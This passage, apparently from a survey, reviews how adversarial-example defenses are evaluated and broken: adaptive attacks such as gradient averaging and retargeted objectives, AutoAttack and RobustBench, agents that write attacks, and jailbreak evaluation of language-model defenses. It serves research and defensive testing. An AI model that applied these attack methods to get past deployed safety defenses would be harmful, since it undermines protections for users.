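Every original attack in the table triggered at least one warning. No warnings appeared for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy. This was a fairly easy test. Pintor and colleagues had picked most of the defenses because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations of them were wrong.

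Even with a more automatic attack, evaluators still had to examine what had gone wrong. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left the "Turning a Weakness" detector with 3% accuracy when it used one loss function and 68% when it used another.

Pintor and colleagues then examined six more models, five of them from RobustBench, and called all six evaluations unreliable. Each had triggered the unlimited-budget warning. That conclusion seems too strong for most of them. The software tried only ten images per model and raised the warning if the attack failed on even one. For five of the models, it failed on two to five of the ten. An attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes needs attention, but those failures don't show that it missed adversarial examples at 8/255. The conclusion is much better supported for the sixth model, on which the unlimited attack failed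 on all ten images.

Pintor and colleagues also caution that a lack of warnings doesn't prove that a model is robust, because their software checks for known faults, as ordinary software tests do.

### Planting an adversarial example

Warnings of this kind are signs of trouble that appear while the attack runs. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues instead gave the attack a problem they knew had a solution, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Two of its four authors, Brendel and Carlini, had also worked on the 2019 paper.

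Their test replaces only the last layer of the defended network. For each test image, the evaluator draws one set of random points well inside the perturbation budget and another set exactly at its edge. The evaluator then trains a new last layer to separate the two sets, and skips the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly. The original image belongs with the inner points, so every sampled point at the edge is an adversarial example for it.

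The evaluator runs the original attack on this altered network and counts how often it finds an adversarial example. For comparison, the evaluator also tries random guessing, with about as many guesses as the attack has queries. If guessing often succeeds, the test was too easy to show much about the attack.

Defenses with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs need two tests. In the first, the planted examples must also get past the detector. In the second, the attack must find examples that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first test by luck if the detector rarely rejects anything, but it should fail the second.

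The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The remaining two are more informative because the test pointed to problems that nobody had yet published. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious mistakes in the code and broke both defenses with stronger attacks. Those attacks passed the test, as did the stronger attacks on the other nine.

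Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense evaluation to a mathematical proof, which a critic can reject by finding an error without proving the opposite. Likewise, a failed test discredits the evaluation even if the defense later turns out to work. A pass is weaker evidence, because the attack has succeeded on a network whose last layer differs from the defended model's. The test also needs redesigning for some classifiers, and it may be impossible for those that rely on generative models.

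### Faults in the attack software

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of the software that runs it. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including Foolbox and CleverHans. The code returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so the evaluator would count a successful attack as a failed one.

The benchmark *AttackBench* (2024) tests the attacks themselves, and it exposed library errors that stopped some attacks from running properly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its results for 102 attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack gets the same number of passes through the network. For each network, the benchmark records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each perturbation budget. An attack scores 100% if it matches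 that lowest accuracy at every budget, and its score falls the further the accuracies it achieves are above the lowest ones.

On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. A defense paper that reports only "we ran APGD" therefore omits information readers need. Reporting every setting was already on the 2019 checklist.

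*AttackBench* scores are relative to the best attack in its collection, so they can't reveal a weakness that all 102 attacks miss. The benchmark also covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so it omits the gradient-free attacks that evaluators need when they suspect gradient masking.

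## Did the advice change practice, and did later claims hold up?

Almost no one who proposed a defense in 2017 tested it with any kind of adaptive attack, but a third did in 2018 and nearly everyone did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-tested thirteen defenses and found every one weaker than its designers had claimed.

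The 2019 paper can't be the only cause of the rise, because the share had already reached a third the year before it appeared. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the rise to community efforts and guidelines in general. They also have a stake in how the advice is judged, since three of the four (Carlini, Brendel and Mądry) helped write it.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports successful attacks on all thirteen defenses it examined. Each had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. The defenses were chosen to illustrate distinct ideas, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, only one was included. Because they were chosen for variety, the result is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. But the paper reports on every defense first selected, so the easy targets were not picked out afterwards.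 The groups behind all thirteen defenses had published their code or supplied it on request, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without considering what the new defense required. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs the rest. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but did not average the gradient over the random deletions. When the attack included that averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 15%. For the version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that the same network reaches with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defenses and call the problem methodological rather than technical.

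### Two ways to fail

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output jumps about and the gradient describes only a minute region around the input. The designers did this on purpose, to make gradients useless. They claimed 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained version.

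The 2019 sanity tests would have cast doubt on that figure. The designers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and had published no curve of accuracy against budget. They had tried transfer attacks but no black-box attack that queries the defended model, which Tramèr and colleagues considered the biggest omission. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly instead of improving. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

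Asymmetrical adversarial training was a much better piece of work. It uses adversarial examples to train one detector for each class. An ordinary classifier first assigns the image to a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects it. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to withstand their attacks, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right", including testing it with an adaptive attack of their own.

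The designers' attack had the wrong objective. It raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, but once the classifier has been fooled into labelling a ship "dog", only the dog detector matters. The attack might use its limited budget to raise the cat detector's score instead. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class first, fooled the classifier into naming it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, which drops the classifier and takes the highest-scoring detector as the answer, it fell from 55% to 37%.

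Most of the 2019 tests would have missed this, because a longer search or more random starts would still have optimized the wrong objective. Two items on the checklist come close to catching it. One suggests a separate attack toward each wrong class, which is a large part of the repair. The other, an unlimited budget, might have exposed the second version, because an attack there can raise its objective by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues propose that evaluators ask more directly whether a higher loss always means a stronger attack.

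### A standard attack

Croce and Hein (2020) saw researchers try to follow the 2019 guidelines and still get the evaluation wrong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense, and built AutoAttack, which requires no tuning.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example. The first two are versions of APGD. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries per image. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if the best loss has stalled, and it resumes from the best image so far.

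The two versions of APGD use different losses, because the usual one, cross-entropy, has a weakness. Its gradient vanishes when the model is almost certain of its answer. A designer who multiplies all of a network's output scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but rounding in the computer can then turn the gradient into zeros. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

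DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_i is the network's score for class i, y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the ratio stays the same.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

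Tramèr and colleagues argued in the same year that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. Once a fixed suite of attacks becomes the standard, designers can also tune a defense against it or happen upon a design that stops it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) combines a standard test with adaptive attacks. Its leaderboard ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack but excludes three kinds of defense: those whose gradients are zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimization loop before answering. These are close to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients from 2018. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they know of no standard test that works reliably on such defenses. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and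 a separate column gives each classifier's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

### What the second column shows

As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. For 94 of them, the best known attack improves on AutoAttack by less than half a percentage point. This is encouraging, though it may be partly because nobody has tried hard to find stronger attacks. k-Winners-Take-All is one of the exceptions. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% after more repeated runs, though this was a different network from the one Tramèr and colleagues broke.

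The other three exceptions each add a component to a network that already had adversarial training, as does one more on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100 (a similar test set with 100 classes). MeanSparse inserts an extra operation into the trained network, and the other method adds a block designed to keep the network's internal state stable.

| Added component | Test set | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
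|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest network | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Every addition appears to improve the network under AutoAttack, but a better attack shows that each one leaves it slightly less robust than before. BPDA showed this for MeanSparse. For the ODE block, adding a transfer attack from the original network was enough, and the 2019 checklist recommends that source. The comparison is slightly biased against the additions, because the networks without them may not have been attacked as hard.

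Which model ranks first also depends on the column used. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures and so names MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model, while the leaderboard ranks the network without MeanSparse first on both test sets.

Adversarial training has held up much better than the additions. Mądry's group reported 45.8% accuracy under attack for its network in 2017, and the leaderboard still lists it at 44.04%. Four other published defenses on the same list score below 2%. The highest score rose from 66.56% in March 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Bunzel's July 2026 survey found no CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard from after 2024.

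Testing at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget and found that the AutoAttack rankings changed. Seventeen CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 distance, and all ten of the ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. The 2019 paper had asked for the full curve of accuracy against budget, but the leaderboard still ranks defenses at a single budget.

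Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it comes to the worst case. Their alternative selects a set of attacks from a large pool and measures how close that set comes to the full pool's best result. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defenses under ℓ∞. The measure builds on *AttackBench* and has the same limitation.

### Can a machine design the attack?

When Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automation, the alternative to a human expert was a fixed program. An AI agent could instead read a defense's code and write an attack for it. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested such agents on 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 were real research code, and the other 24 came from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defenses as tidy exercises. An attack counted as a success if it cut a model's accuracy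 to less than half of its normal value.

An agent running Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. By the July conference version, Carlini and colleagues had combined several agents to raise the best results to 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses.

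Most of the failures were programming difficulties that had little to do with adversarial examples. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got only 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, and only 22 to produce gradients. It got a single-step attack working on 13 and a PGD attack working on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Since programming caused most of the failures and the models are now several generations old, the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

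Cheap automated attacks would let researchers re-test more defenses. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers rarely regard breaking one defense as a publishable contribution, so re-tests tend to come in batches of eight to thirteen, and most defenses never get one. In March 2025, agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Successful attacks would still need checking, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they themselves may have run some defenses in a simplified form or with poor settings.

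In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents with access to more than 30 earlier attack methods for language models had devised new ones that outperformed them. This casts some doubt on the 2020 conclusion about automation. However, the agents worked toward a score that people had defined for them, and defining that score is much of the difficulty with language models.

### Language models

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the ICML 2026 version of a position paper by Rando and colleagues, argues that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for images. Two of its four authors, Rando and Carlini, now work at Anthropic.

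A program can count how often an image classifier gives the wrong label. Jailbreaks are harder to score because success depends on whether the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Errors can also favour the defender. If a defense filters outputs with a model much like the judge, both may miss the same harmful text, and the defense gets a nearly perfect score.

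Measuring how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness is also harder for language models than for classifiers. If a classifier rejects every input, its accuracy on ordinary inputs is plainly low. A language model that refuses every request is safe but useless. But no single test set captures the loss from a milder defense, because people use language models for so many tasks.

Without a perturbation budget, evaluators also can't inspect a curve of accuracy against budget. Some attackers who have the model's parameters may even retrain it. At the other extreme, a user can type in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which meets a literal definition of success but reveals nothing.

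Automated search for attacks works less well on language models than on image classifiers. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a program can follow a gradient, and automated attacks on images are stronger than human ones. Text consists of separate units, and Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search over it as close to random search. People still find the strongest attacks on language models. A white-box attack on a language model may therefore do worse than a black-box one even if the defense masks no gradients. This weakens one of the most useful sanity tests of 2019, which treats that result as a sign of masked gradients.

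Repeating a test is often impossible as well, because developers update closed models without saying so.

In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses for language models and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

Newer papers at least routinely include adaptive tests. *APEX* (2026), published in October, proposes a defense for AI agents and reports that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on two benchmarks. On another benchmark, its designers tried an existing automated attack, found it little better than the original attacks, and left it out of the reported stress tests because it added so little to them. The paper discloses this and notes that a proper test there would need other attack strategies. An adaptive attack that barely improves on a static one ought to prompt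 a search for a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues had called such a result a red flag six years earlier, when discussing a defense called Mixup Inference. Once they attacked that defense properly, its accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the undefended network's 42.5%.

Official terminology is still in draft. On 9 November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the same parts that make up a threat model in the 2019 paper, and describes ways to mitigate them. NIST intends it as a common language for later standards and practice guides on assessing security. Any rule about adaptive testing would have to go in those later documents.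 The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.
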